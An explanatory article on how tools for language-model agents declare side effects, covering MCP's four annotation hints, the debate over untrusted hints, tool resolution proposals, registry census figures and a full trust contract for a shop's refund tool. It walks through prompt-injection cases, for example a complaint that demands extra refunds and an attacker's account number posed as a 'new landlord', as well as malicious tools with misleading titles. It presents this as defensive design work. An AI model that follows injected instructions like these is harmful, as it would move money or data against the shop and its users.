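# Declaring the side effects of tools used by language-model agents, and writing trust contracts for those tools

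## Tools, side effects and who has to be trusted

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The actions are calls to tools, which are programs that take structured arguments and do things like search a database, send an email or refund a customer. Some calls only bring information into the conversation, while others change something outside it. Any such change is a side effect. Sending data to another party is also a side effect, even if the call doesn't delete or overwrite anything.

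The software around the model has to decide which tool calls to allow, and it can only decide well if it has some description of what each tool does to the world. A side-effect declaration provides that description in machine-readable form. A trust contract is a declaration plus conditions that some component checks or enforces. Programmers have used both for decades in other kinds of software, where they could usually assume that each call was intended. That assumption is shaky when the caller is a language model.

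### One tool call, step by step

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits when it released the version of 28 July 2026. In MCP, a host is the application, such as a chat program or code editor, that runs the model and forwards its tool calls. A server is a program that offers tools to a host. It may run on the user's machine or someone else's, and often a third party wrote it. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for security policy and user consent.

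Suppose a shop runs an agent for its support staff, and one of the agent's tools has the name `issue_refund`. A refund then goes like this:

1. The host asks the server which tools it has. The server replies with a list of definitions, and the host puts them into the model's input along with the conversation.
2. A support worker asks for 30 dollars back on a lamp that arrived cracked. The model produces a piece of structured text containing the name `issue_refund` and some arguments.
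3. Ordinary code in the host reads that text and sends a matching request to the server.
4. The server runs its own code, which contacts the payment company and moves the money.
5. The server returns a result. The host appends it to the model's input and runs the model again, and the model either answers the worker or asks for another call.

No money moves in step 2. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* that the model never calls a tool itself, and that a regular, deterministic program makes the call on its behalf. This leaves room for a gate between the model's text and the server's code. A gate is ordinary code that allows, holds or refuses a call, so clever wording in an email can't persuade it.

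The server has too little information to do this job well alone. Under MCP's design, the host keeps the full conversation and passes each server only the context it needs. The refund server receives a payment number and an amount, so it has no way to verify whether the worker wanted that refund or the model made it up. Any check that depends on what the user asked for has to run in the host.

### What the definition of a tool leaves out

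Here is a plausible definition of the refund tool, in the format that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) prescribes:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund a customer's payment.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "payment_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount_cents": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["payment_id", "amount_cents"]
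  }
}
```

The name identifies the tool, the description helps the model decide when to use it, and the schema fixes the shape of the arguments. (The Model Context Protocol project's site lists even the description as optional.) These fields give a model enough information to produce a well-formed call, but far too little for a gate to judge the call.

The tool presumably takes money out of the shop's account. It may also email the customer, put the lamp back into stock, or report the sale to an analytics company, and its definition would look the same in every case.

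Suppose a customer paid 80 dollars, the host sends a refund of 30, and the connection drops before the result comes back. If the host or the model tries again, the customer will have received either 30 dollars or 60, depending on code that neither the host nor the model can see. Trying again is harmless if the tool is idempotent, meaning that a second call adds nothing to the effect of the first. The tool's definition also doesn't show whether a refund can be undone. The shop may be able to void it within the hour, or it may have to ask the customer to return the money.

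Finally, tools differ in whose credentials they use. A tool might act under the support worker's login, with the worker's spending limit, or it might hold one key for the whole company. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the second arrangement as "the classic confused-deputy position". The tool server acts with its own credentials on behalf of many callers, so a caller can get it to do things that the caller has no right to do. The foundation recommends checking, on every call, that the caller is allowed to act on the specific object requested.

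An author could answer all of these questions in plain English in the description, but that text is mainly for the model, and a gate needs fields that code can test. Plain English also goes out of date without anyone noticing.

### Three failures that need different remedies

When an agent does damage through a tool, the fault may lie with the model, a careless tool author or a dishonest one. Distinguishing these cases matters because a remedy for one often doesn't address the others.

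A model can misuse a tool that works as described. Sometimes it simply makes a mistake, such as giving the wrong payment number. Adam and colleagues saw Claude 4.5 Haiku copy a configuration file containing a private key into a new project. When told to publish the project, the model published the key too, although both tools it used worked as described.

An attacker can also cause this failure deliberately. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The attack works because the user's request and the text of a web page or an email all reach the model as input, and models cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from the attacker's, according to the Model Context Protocol project's blog post on tool annotations. For example, a customer's complaint might state that shop policy requires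 a full refund on three other orders. If the model goes along with it, `issue_refund` works correctly and the shop loses the money. A more accurate declaration would not have prevented that by itself, but a limit on the arguments, a cap on the total, or a requirement that a person approve the call would help.

An honest author can misdescribe a tool. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool described as writing content to a file path. The code does so, but first it sends the tool's name and the number of bytes to a metrics service. The author probably considered this housekeeping. For a company with a closed-source codebase it may be a leak, and a host could have avoided using the tool there if the author had declared it. The remedy is to compare the code with the declaration, which is feasible because the author isn't trying to hide anything.

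A malicious author can label a tool read-only and have it delete the user's files. Reading the source code helps only if the server runs the same code, and a test run helps only if the tool behaves the same way in production. The user can still impose limits that hold whatever the author claims, such as a sandbox (a closed environment for running code) without network access or a credential that cannot write. The user can also choose not to install the server, which is an underrated option.

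Published defences differ in how far they protect against malice as well as carelessness. Adam and colleagues trust the user, the user's inputs and the policy, and distrust the model and the remote server. But where tool authors are concerned, they protect against "a negligent or confused tool developer", and they put tampering with the server's machine, operating system or compiled programs out of scope.

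### Two meanings of "trust contract"

People use the term "trust contract" in two senses. It can mean a list of what the host may rely on about a tool, for example that `issue_refund` never pays out more than the original payment, or that a repeated call has no further effect. It can also mean a contract that sets how much authority the tool gets, for example by giving it a payment key that can refund at most 100 dollars a day.

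A tool can do well on one count and badly on the other. An accurately described refund tool still endangers the company if it has an unlimited company key. A tool the host has no information about may be harmless if it runs without network access, files or credentials. In practice, the less authority a tool has, the less the host needs to rely on claims about it.

A statement about a tool is a contract only if something enforces it. The Model Context Protocol blog post distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. Suppose a server claims that its reporting tool only reads from the shop's database. If the host skips its confirmation dialog because of that claim, the claim is a hint, and the shop may lose data if it is false. The claim is a contract if the tool's database account has no write permission, because the tool then can't change the data, whatever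 its author intended.

According to the post, a statement that is useful only when it is true needs a contract in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. A display name can be a hint, because the worst outcome of a wrong one is a bad label on the screen.

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked early on what a client could do with a flag it cannot trust. The project compromised by declaring every annotation a hint, and the standard requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This applies to all four of MCP's behavioural hints, such as the one for read-only tools. The rule is reasonable for a company that runs its own servers, because it can base policy on the hints, but someone who has just installed a stranger's server can rely on them for almost nothing.

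### Where the ideas come from

The closest ancestor of these side-effect declarations is HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. Every HTTP request names a method, such as GET or DELETE. The IETF standard *RFC 9110* defines a method as safe if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. A method is idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect as one. Both properties exist to support automation. Search-engine crawlers can follow links because safe requests are not expected to cause harm, and a program that loses its connection can repeat an idempotent request without human approval.

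These promises cover only what the client asked for, and a server may still do other things. The standard mentions that a safe request for an advertisement will often charge the advertiser. It also covers addresses like "page?do=delete", where fetching the page deletes something. The owner must disable the action for safe methods, or any crawler that follows the link will trigger it.

HTTP contributes the vocabulary and the practice of tying each property to something a client can do with it. The scheme worked because it had a short shared list of methods, each marked safe or not in IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014). Tools have no such list, because every author invents new ones. When MCP runs over HTTP, a weather lookup and a refund are both sent as POST requests. POST is by definition neither safe nor idempotent, so the method no longer distinguishes them.

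Two further assumptions fail when a model is the client. A read-only request can do harm if an attacker chose its address, because the model may write private data into that address. Idempotence does not make retries safe either, because it covers only identical requests, and a model that tries again writes a new one, perhaps with a slightly different amount.

Effect systems come from research on programming languages. *Types and Effects* (Lucassen, 1987) and *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (Lucassen and Gifford, 1988) gave every expression in a program both a type and an effect. The type describes the value the expression may return, and the effect describes what it may do to the state of the computation and in which region of that state. The definition of `issue_refund` specifies a type but no effect.

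When programs pass procedures around as values, nobody can work out in advance which procedure will call which. Agents have a worse form of this problem. Lucassen attached the effect to the procedure, so that it stays with the procedure wherever it is passed, and had programmers supply enough information for the compiler to verify effects without ever estimating them. Attaching effects also works well for tools, but the verification doesn't carry over. A compiler has access to the code and can refuse to build the program, while a host often has only what the server sends it, and the model chooses its sequence of calls while the agent is running.

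The word "contract" comes from Meyer. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) starts with the example of a Paris courier who delivers within four hours if the parcel weighs no more than 5 kilograms and the client pays 100 francs. Likewise, a software routine has preconditions, which the caller must ensure, and postconditions, which the routine guarantees in return. For the refund tool, a precondition might be that the amount does not exceed what remains of the payment, and a postcondition might be that exactly one new refund of that amount exists.

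The scheme also treats a broken precondition as a bug in the caller and a broken postcondition as a bug in the routine. Meyer concluded that only one party needs to be responsible for each condition, and he argued against "defensive" checking of everything twice, because redundant checks add complexity, which leads to bugs. But he was writing about contracts "between honest parties", with programmers on both sides who could find and fix a bug. A model that breaks a precondition may do so again, or may be following an attacker's instructions, so tools need the redundant checks. MCP requires servers to validate all their inputs, and a careful host also checks the arguments.

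*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) supplies the other sense of a trust contract, which concerns authority. Its glossary includes a term that fits the case of a malicious tool author. The term is confinement, which means letting "a borrowed program" use data while preventing it from releasing the data. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarize the paper's principles in a line each. Least privilege means working with the smallest set of powers needed for the job. Fail-safe defaults mean basing access "on permission rather than exclusion", so a gate built on this principle refuses a tool that has no contract. Complete mediation means checking every access, so every tool call an agent makes goes through the gate.

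Access control assigns authority to a principal, the entity that receives permissions and answers for their use. An agent running under a support worker's login has that worker's permissions. If a customer's email injects an instruction to issue a refund and the agent follows it, the access check allows the refund, because support accounts may issue refunds and the check can't tell that the request came from the customer. Least privilege reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it, because an agent whose job is to give refunds must be able to give them. If the agent's key has a daily refund cap of 100 dollars, an attacker can still take 100 dollars a day.

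## Declaring effects with the four hints of the Model Context Protocol

MCP already has a small vocabulary for side effects. Since the revision of 26 March 2025, a server has been able to attach four true-or-false fields to each tool it offers, in an optional object named `annotations`. The author of the refund tool could add this to its definition:

```json
"annotations": {
  "readOnlyHint": false,
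  "destructiveHint": true,
  "idempotentHint": false,
  "openWorldHint": true
}
```

A host would then treat `issue_refund` as a tool that changes things, may destroy something, has further effects if called again, and interacts with the outside world. These four values are also the defaults, so the host should treat the tool the same way if the object is omitted.

### What each hint means

The definitions below come from the Model Context Protocol's schema reference. The last column follows *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), the MCP blog post that distinguishes hints from contracts.

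| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a host might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes (if false, it only adds things) | true | Show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no additional effect on the environment | false | Retry after a failure |
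| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an open world of outside entities, as a web search does (if false, its domain is closed, like that of a memory tool) | true | Treat the output as possibly hostile text |

In the schema, `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` have meaning only when `readOnlyHint` is false, since a tool that changes nothing can't destroy anything. The four true-or-false hints allow sixteen combinations, but this rule reduces them to ten distinct meanings, two for read-only tools and eight for the rest.

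Every default is the cautious value, and programmers can easily lose that caution by accident. In JavaScript a missing field behaves like `false` in a condition, so the line `if (tool.annotations?.destructiveHint) warn()` skips the warning for every tool whose author declared nothing. Correct code fills in the defaults first:

```ts
const a = tool.annotations ?? {};
const readOnly    = a.readOnlyHint ?? false;
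const destructive = !readOnly && (a.destructiveHint ?? true);
const idempotent  = readOnly || (a.idempotentHint ?? false);
const openWorld   = a.openWorldHint ?? true;
```

Honest authors can disagree about how to apply these definitions. A web search counts as read-only because it modifies nothing, although it sends the query to another company. Only `openWorldHint` relates to that side effect, and it has the same value for a tool that sends data out as for one that brings in text from strangers. `destructiveHint` covers deleting and overwriting, not whether anyone can undo the change. An email to the wrong customer is additive because it adds a message and overwrites nothing, but it is also permanent. What counts as the "open world" depends on the deployment. According to the Model Context Protocol post, "external" could mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the local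 machine.

### Six tools, annotated

Suppose the shop from the refund example also lets its agent look up orders, create payment links and tidy a shared folder. One defensible set of annotations would be this (a dash marks a hint with no meaning for that tool):

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Open world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_orders` looks up orders in the shop's database | true | – | – | false |
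| `issue_refund` returns money to a customer | false | true | false | true |
| `create_checkout_link` makes a page where a customer can pay | false | false | false | true |
| `delete_file` erases a file for good | false | true | true | false |
| `move_to_bin` moves a file to a recoverable bin | false | true | true | false |
| `manage_files` reads or deletes a file, depending on an `action` argument | false | true | true | false |

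`search_orders` reads only the shop's own database, so the closed-world label is accurate. But order records can contain notes that customers wrote, and a note may contain a prompt injection. A host that treats the label as a sign that the output is safe will let the attack through. A cautious tool author could set `openWorldHint` to true.

`destructiveHint` is the difficult field for `issue_refund`. A refund adds a record to the payment company's books and overwrites nothing, so an author who reads the definition literally could set the field to false. The host might then drop its warning from a call that pays out money. Leaving the field at true causes, at most, an unnecessary warning.

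Calling `create_checkout_link` returns a web address, but it also creates a payment link at the payment company that a customer can use, so the tool isn't read-only. It isn't destructive, because the call only adds something. Unless the tool checks for duplicates, a second call creates a second link, so it isn't idempotent either. If the model got the price wrong, any harm occurs when the customer pays, perhaps days after the agent has finished. None of the four hints covers an effect that a call makes possible but doesn't itself cause.

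`move_to_bin` is awkward because the user can get the file back. The schema settles it all the same, since false would mean that the tool performs only additive changes, and taking a file out of its folder isn't additive. The idempotent label for deletion follows the documentation of Nuxt, a web framework with a kit for building MCP servers, which annotates its example delete tool as both destructive and idempotent because deleting twice is the same as deleting once. (This assumes that nobody creates a new file under the old name in between.)

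`manage_files` must carry the hints of its worst action. The last three rows therefore have identical values, although one tool erases files permanently, another keeps them recoverable, and the third may do nothing except read. A host that has only the hints must treat all three the same way.

### The dispute over untrusted hints

Spahr-Summers, who questioned the use of a flag that a client cannot trust, did accept that the information would be very useful if it were reliable. Basil Hosmer of Anthropic, who wrote the original proposal, took a harder line. The Model Context Protocol post quotes him arguing that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers, that this applied to all of them, "even `title`", and that it applied especially to those describing how a tool operates. (`title` is a fifth annotation, a display name for people to read.)

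Calling every annotation a hint was a compromise that let clients decide how much to trust each one. A client may rely more on annotations from a server it knows well than on those from an unfamiliar server. The rule in the schema reference is closer to Hosmer's position: clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

The cautious defaults make Hosmer's rule easy to follow. A host can replace an untrusted server's annotations with an empty object and run the code above, which then treats every tool on that server as destructive, unsafe to repeat and open to the world. The host loses no protection, because a hint that departs from its default can only relax a check. However, the host now has to ask about harmless lookups too, which is less convenient.

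Hosmer's rule seems right for any decision that removes a check. For other decisions, such as how to group tools in a menu, the compromise is more useful because a false hint does little damage. A misleading display name can do harm, though. Under the schema's order of precedence, a host shows a tool's title rather than its name, so a dishonest author can give a deletion tool the title "View files", and a user may approve the call because of that label.

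The post reports that, in practice, most clients treat every installed server as trusted. A user who installs strangers' servers therefore loses most of the protection the compromise was meant to provide.

### Five questions for a new hint

People have proposed many more hints since 2025. To judge them, the Model Context Protocol post offers a tentative set of five questions:

1. **What client behaviour does it enable?** If no client would act differently, the hint probably doesn't belong in the protocol. The maintainer Jonathan Hefner raised this against an early draft of a proposal for governance annotations, because he couldn't see what a client would do with them.
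2. **Does it need trust to be useful?** A proposal should state this openly, because the answer determines which clients can use the hint.
3. **Could `_meta` handle it instead?** Every tool definition has a free-form `_meta` field that accepts private keys such as `com.example/my-field`. This suits an organization that runs both the server and the host, but off-the-shelf clients won't read a key they don't know.
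4. **Does it help reason about combinations?** A hint is worth more if it helps a client work out what several tools could do together.
5. **Is it a hint or a contract?** If the value of the statement depends on its being true, it belongs in a layer that can enforce it.

The questions can be tried on a hypothetical `recoverableHint`, which would let hosts treat `move_to_bin` more gently than `delete_file`. It would pass the first question, because a host could show a milder dialog. The host would have to trust the hint, and the hint would add little about combinations of tools. The fifth question counts against it, because a user who approves a deletion believing the file is recoverable loses the file if the hint is false. The proposer would probably end up using a private key in `_meta`, which the post also recommends for gathering evidence before making a formal proposal.

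`readOnlyHint` itself would have done poorly on this list of questions. Its main use is to let a host skip a confirmation, and the post concedes that a host can't act on the hint when it comes from an untrusted server. The questions seem better suited to keeping the vocabulary small than to explaining why it contains the hints it does. The drawback of a small vocabulary is that it can't distinguish the three file tools in the table.

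### Tool resolution: hints that fit the arguments

The problem with `manage_files` is that a tool has one fixed set of hints while its effect depends on the arguments. SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, proposed to solve this with a mechanism called tool resolution. (The account belongs to Sam Morrow of GitHub, and a SEP, or Specification Enhancement Proposal, is the formal way to suggest a change to MCP.) A call would go like this:

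1. The server lists `manage_files` with worst-case hints and a `resolve` field, which indicates that more specific hints are available.
2. The model writes a call with `action` set to `read`.
3. Before making the call, the host sends the tool's name and the intended arguments to the server in a new kind of request, `tools/resolve`.
4. The server returns the complete tool definition again, now with `readOnlyHint` true and `destructiveHint` false.
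5. The host applies its policy to the new hints and makes the call without a dialog. Had `action` been `delete`, the hints would have stayed destructive and the host would have asked.

A host that doesn't support the new request can ignore the `resolve` field and rely on the original hints, so those must describe the worst case. Morrow's main argument is that fixed hints cause too many prompts, and that people who see too many stop reading them.

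The first version of the proposal returned only the annotations. A reviewer, findleyr, warned against needing a separate preliminary request for each kind of information, and Morrow changed the proposal to return a full tool definition. That would let later extensions add the permissions a particular call needs, or its cost. Morrow's own use case is GitHub's server, which would ideally read public repositories without asking for access to private ones. With one fixed requirement per tool, it has to request the broader permission from everybody.

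Connor Peet of Microsoft pointed out in review that returning the full definition creates a new problem. The definition includes the argument schema, and if the second schema differs from the first, the arguments the host has just sent may no longer be valid. He suggested leaving out the fields that cannot change.

Tool resolution doesn't make the hints more trustworthy, because the resolved hints come from the same server as the fixed ones and a dishonest author can falsify both. It can also leak private data. The Model Context Protocol's page on tools advises clients to show a tool's inputs to the user before calling the server, so that data doesn't leak through the arguments. With `tools/resolve`, the host sends the arguments to the server before deciding whether to ask the user. If a prompt injection has put a customer's address into them, the server receives the address before any dialog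 appears. A careful host would therefore resolve calls only on servers it would trust with the arguments.

A server author can get much of the benefit today by splitting `manage_files` into `read_file` and `delete_file`, each with its own accurate hints. This makes the list of tools longer, and the Model Context Protocol project observed when it published its roadmap in August 2026 that models tend to choose tools less well as the list grows. Splitting is clearly better for a tool with two actions but may not be for one with forty.

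### Where the proposals stand

None of the proposed hints has become part of the standard. The newest revision dates from 28 July 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no changes to the four hints and no `tools/resolve`. Annotations are still optional, and the rule about untrusted servers still applies.

A Tool Annotations Interest Group, led by Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, discusses the open proposals. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, lists four of them as drafts:

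- SEP-1862, tool resolution
- SEP-1913, which covers trust and sensitivity and would label the data in results as well
- SEP-1984, a comprehensive set of annotations
- SEP-2417, on model preferences for tools

The group can only recommend changes. In late November 2026, the Model Context Protocol site still listed as open questions whether hints should be able to change between calls and whether results should also have annotations. As of 28 November, no accepted or final proposal in the project's official index concerned tool annotations.

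The next release is due on 30 March 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated on 16 November. Accepted proposals must be final and merged by mid-January. An older proposal also needs a sponsor from a working group or the Core Maintainers before its next formal review, and reviewers give priority to five areas that do not include the tool hints. The roadmap's item on "primitive annotations" concerns a different feature, which marks the intended audience and priority of a piece of content. The March release will therefore probably not change the four hints. Anyone writing a contract now should use the existing hints and put anything further in `_meta` or in the host's own configuration.

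### How authors use the hints

The largest count so far comes from *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026), which is mainly about what goes wrong when agents retry or undo calls. Its snapshot of the official MCP registry, taken on 27 July 2026, contained 18,688 distinct servers. About half had no remote address, so nobody could query them without installing them. Trofimov and Novikov asked the other 9,234 for their lists of tools. Of those, 4,838 returned at least one tool, and nearly all the rest failed to connect. The lists contained 98,291 tools, none of which were called.

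One publisher, registered as `io.github.pipeworx-io`, runs 1,274 of those servers and offers 44,227 of the tools, or 45.0% of the total. All of its tools have all four fields. The picture changes a good deal without it:

| Share of tools that | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| have at least one of the four fields | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| have all four | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| have none | 26.0% | 47.2% |
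| set `destructiveHint` although they claim to be read-only | 52.8% | 26.0% |
| set `destructiveHint` where it has a meaning | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| assert that they are destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The presence of a field is weak evidence that anyone thought about its value, so the 74.0% does not establish that most authors describe the effects of their tools. The largest publisher appears to use a template. The most common combination in the census (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) covers 39.9% of all tools, but only 7.3% when Trofimov and Novikov exclude that publisher. The template's values may be well chosen, but the census counts that one choice tens of thousands of times. Most of the tools that set `destructiveHint` are also marked read-only, which makes the field meaningless for them.

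The census also does not show whether the hints are true. It records what servers declare and explicitly draws no conclusions about intent. The accuracy of the read-only hint matters most, because that hint lets a host skip a dialog, and more than half of all the tools are declared read-only.

The 3.1% counts only tools whose authors declared them destructive, so it is not an estimate of how many tools can destroy something. A host that follows the standard must also treat every tool without annotations as destructive, which raises the share of tools treated this way to at least 29%, and to at least 50% outside the largest publisher. A host that warned before every call to these tools would interrupt its users constantly. This may partly explain the variation that the Model Context Protocol post notes in how strictly clients honour the defaults.

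The census left out servers that users install on their own machines. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) covers a large group of these, the ones distributed through npm, a package manager for JavaScript. Afsar drew 400 of the 7,258 npm servers at random and tried to start each one once, without credentials or repairs. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools. Of these tools, 58.8% had no annotations, compared with 47.2% of the tools on remote servers that were not from the largest publisher.

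Of the 194 servers in this sample with at least one tool, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. Afsar reports that an earlier, unreleased run found four servers that annotated only some of their tools. This suggests that developers, or the libraries they use, decide about annotations once per project. If so, a missing hint reflects how someone set up the project and carries almost no information about the tool. Hints seem to vary a little more between tools on remote servers. Trofimov and Novikov found that 76.7% of remote servers with several tools and at least one hint used more than one combination of values, though on the median server with any hints, a single combination covered 79.4% of the tools.

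Even MCP's own example code was slow to adopt the hints. The "Everything" server exists to demonstrate the protocol's features to developers, yet only one of its 18 tools had annotations until May 2026, fourteen months after the hints entered the standard. Ola Hungerford, a maintainer who posts as olaservo, then annotated the rest (olaservo, 2026, *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*).

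In a hand-picked set of 24 reference and popular community servers, Afsar found that 41.5% of tools lacked annotations, 17.3 percentage points fewer than in the random draw. A developer who tests a host's policy only on such servers will see fewer unannotated tools, and so fewer confirmation dialogs, than users who install from the whole registry.

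## Writing a full contract for one tool

The four MCP hints cannot express a spending limit, a window for undoing a call, or the identity under which a tool acts. A fuller contract can include all three. In *Tools, Permissions, and Side Effects*, a chapter of a manual on building agents, Nakrani proposes a "Tool Trust Contract" with seven properties: permission, input schema, side effects, idempotency, rollback, rate limits and audit logging. Under this proposal, an agent may not call a tool until someone has declared all seven. This is a practitioner's proposal without supporting experiments, so the case for each field rests on argument and any measurements by others.

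The chapter's worked example is a refund tool, so it is easy to apply to the shop's `issue_refund`. For each field, the shop needs to know what the field prevents and which component enforces it.

### Permission and arguments

The permission field records whose identity the tool uses and what that identity may access. In Nakrani's sample, the tool acts under an identity created for the task and can refund only the named customer's own transactions, so a prompt injection can't get another customer's order refunded.

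The payment company should enforce as much of this as it can, because its checks hold even if the host and the tool's server both have bugs. *Advanced error handling*, a documentation page from the payment company Stripe, recommends a restricted key with only the permissions the requests need. Such a key can exclude payouts. These keys usually restrict types of operation, not individual customers, so the tool's server still has to check who owns the payment. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a refund can only go back to the original payment method, and the refunds on a charge can't add up to more than the charge. An attacker therefore can't send the money to a new account, but can still get a free lamp by having their own purchase refunded.

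A type such as "integer" rules out very few harmful arguments. Nakrani adds constraints: the customer must match the one in the task, the transaction must belong to that customer, and the amount must be between one cent and 5,000 dollars. That upper limit would still allow a 5,000-dollar refund on an 80-dollar order. A better limit is the part of the payment that the shop hasn't refunded yet, which the server can look up. Only the host can check the customer against the task, because the server doesn't see the conversation.

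*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) measured how much checking the arguments of tool calls reduces successful attacks. Its gate turns the user's request into a list of permitted calls before the agent reads any outside text. For a payment, the gate can require the recipient and amount to match the request and allow the call only once. The researchers attacked an agent running Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, with a mix of injected content and poisoned memories. The attacks succeeded 45.4% of the time without a defence, 5.1% with the full gate, and 24.0% when only the checks on argument values were removed. Those checks accounted for almost half of the improvement.

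In another of their tests, the gate let through an attack in which the attacker's account number appeared in the user's own request as that of a "new landlord". A support desk is badly exposed to this attack because workers routinely paste customers' emails into their requests. The host should look up the customer and the payment in the shop's ticket system rather than take them from the text of the request.

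### Classifying by the least reversible effect

Nakrani puts every tool into one of three classes:

- **READ:** the tool changes nothing, so the agent may call it freely.
- **REVERSIBLE-WRITE:** someone can fully undo the change, by a known mechanism and within a known time. The agent may call the tool within the autonomy it has.
- **IRREVERSIBLE-WRITE:** nobody can fully undo the change. The agent needs approval, or limits tight enough to make the particular action effectively reversible.

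To classify a tool, the team traces everything that a call sets off, including in systems the tool's author doesn't own, and uses the class of the effect that is hardest to undo. Nakrani wants this to be a group review because authors tend to classify only the part they wrote. For the shop's refund tool, the review might produce this list:

| Effect of a refund | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|
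| The lamp goes back into the stock count | Yes |
| The money leaves the shop's balance | Sometimes, for a short while |
| The customer gets a confirmation email | No |

The last row makes the tool an IRREVERSIBLE-WRITE. Yet Nakrani's sample contract labels its refund tool REVERSIBLE-WRITE, on the grounds that the payment provider reverses refunds within 24 hours. Nakrani explains in the same chapter that a refund with an email attached should count as irreversible, so the label can be right only for a shop that sends no email.

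Stripe emails the customer about a refund if the charge belongs to a saved customer with an email address and the shop has turned on refund emails. Someone at the shop can therefore change the tool's correct class by changing that setting, without editing the tool or its contract.

The money is hard to get back too. The sample names `void_refund` as its rollback, but Stripe lets a shop cancel only some card refunds, for a short period, and only by hand in its web dashboard. A program can cancel a refund only in special cases, such as when Stripe is still waiting for the customer's bank details. Otherwise, Stripe's *Canceling a refund* tells the shop to create a new charge for the same amount, such as by sending a payment link. The new charge is compensation rather than an undo, because the customer may decline to pay. A card refund through Stripe is therefore irreversible for an agent, even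 with the emails off.

Under this rule, most tools that write anything end up in the top class, because most business tools notify somebody. The class then no longer separates a five-dollar refund from a deleted account. It helps to judge reversibility and stakes separately. Nakrani requires approval for a change of subscription plan because a reversible change can still be expensive. Conversely, a five-dollar refund is irreversible but costs little. The shop can therefore label the tool accurately and still let the agent issue refunds of up to 50 dollars without approval, which is also the sample's threshold for ordinary customers.

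Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, use a broader rubric. They grade tools as low, medium or high risk according to whether the effect is reversible, whether outsiders can observe it and whether it transfers value. Transferring value is enough to make a refund high-risk. Two people labelled the tools in the benchmark, and when they disagreed, Iyer and Babu used the higher label, because a label that is too high only adds an authorization step. That seems right for a borderline case, but a shop that chooses the higher label for every tool will train its staff to approve requests without reading them.

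Some evidence suggests that this field needs human review. In *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026), language models inferred contracts for 100 synthetic tools. Given each tool's argument schema, the models recovered the preconditions almost perfectly (an average F1 score of 0.99 out of 1), but they matched the risk label only 67% of the time. Adding documentation didn't help. Risk labels are judgments, so part of the gap may be reasonable disagreement, but a team that generates its contracts automatically should at least have a person check the risk label. No component can check the label when a call arrives, and the gate just applies whatever policy the shop has attached to the class.

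### Idempotency and rollback

An idempotency key is a token that a caller attaches to a request so that the server can recognise a repeat. Nakrani's sample computes the key from the customer, the transaction and the amount. If the same key arrives twice, the tool returns the first result and doesn't pay again. This works when a connection drops and the retry is identical, but it fails in two ordinary situations.

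Suppose a customer pays 80 dollars for an order that includes two lamps at 30 dollars each. One arrives cracked, and the agent refunds 30 dollars. That evening the customer unpacks the other lamp, which is also cracked. The second refund has the same customer, transaction and amount, so it gets the same key. The tool returns the first refund's result, the agent reports success, and the customer never gets the second 30 dollars.

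Suppose the first refund goes through but the reply gets lost. The model writes another call, this time for 29.99. The new amount produces a new key, so the server treats the call as a new refund, and the customer receives a total of 59.99 dollars for one lamp. The payment company's cap doesn't block the second refund, because the total is still below 80.

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* suggests random keys, and Stripe's server returns an error if a request reuses a key with different parameters. The IETF draft standard *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (2022) also recommends returning an error in this case. In the sample, a changed amount could never trigger this error, because changing the amount also changes the key.

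The key should identify the support worker's request for a refund, not the refund's details. The host can create a random key for each new request and attach it to every attempt at that request. The model should not choose the key or decide when to create a new one. The server should also keep its own record of used keys, because Stripe may delete a key once it is 24 hours old and then treat a request with that key as new. An agent that resumes on Monday could therefore repeat Friday's refund.

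The rollback field states the exact action that undoes a call, how long that action works and what it restores. The field may be most useful as a check on whether the tool's declared class is correct. Under Nakrani's rule, a tool is irreversible if no rollback can be named for it, so the shop's entry for card refunds has to be "none".

### Rate limits and the audit log

The sample allows three refunds per run, five per customer per day and twenty per agent per minute. These limits stop a model that is stuck in a loop and, together with the cap on the amount, bound the loss from an attack. The host can count the calls in one run, but the server should keep the count per customer, because two agents in separate hosts could each stay within the limit and together exceed it.

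Li and colleagues tested use limits along with other checks on 285 unauthorized calls proposed to their gate. A permission that named only the tool admitted 89% of them. Also requiring the arguments to come from the right source reduced this to 81%, requiring the right stage of the task reduced it to 41%, and limiting the number of uses reduced it to under 2%. The checks blocked no legitimate calls. The size of each reduction means little, because the researchers had added repeated and out-of-order calls to the set themselves, but each check caught calls that the others missed.

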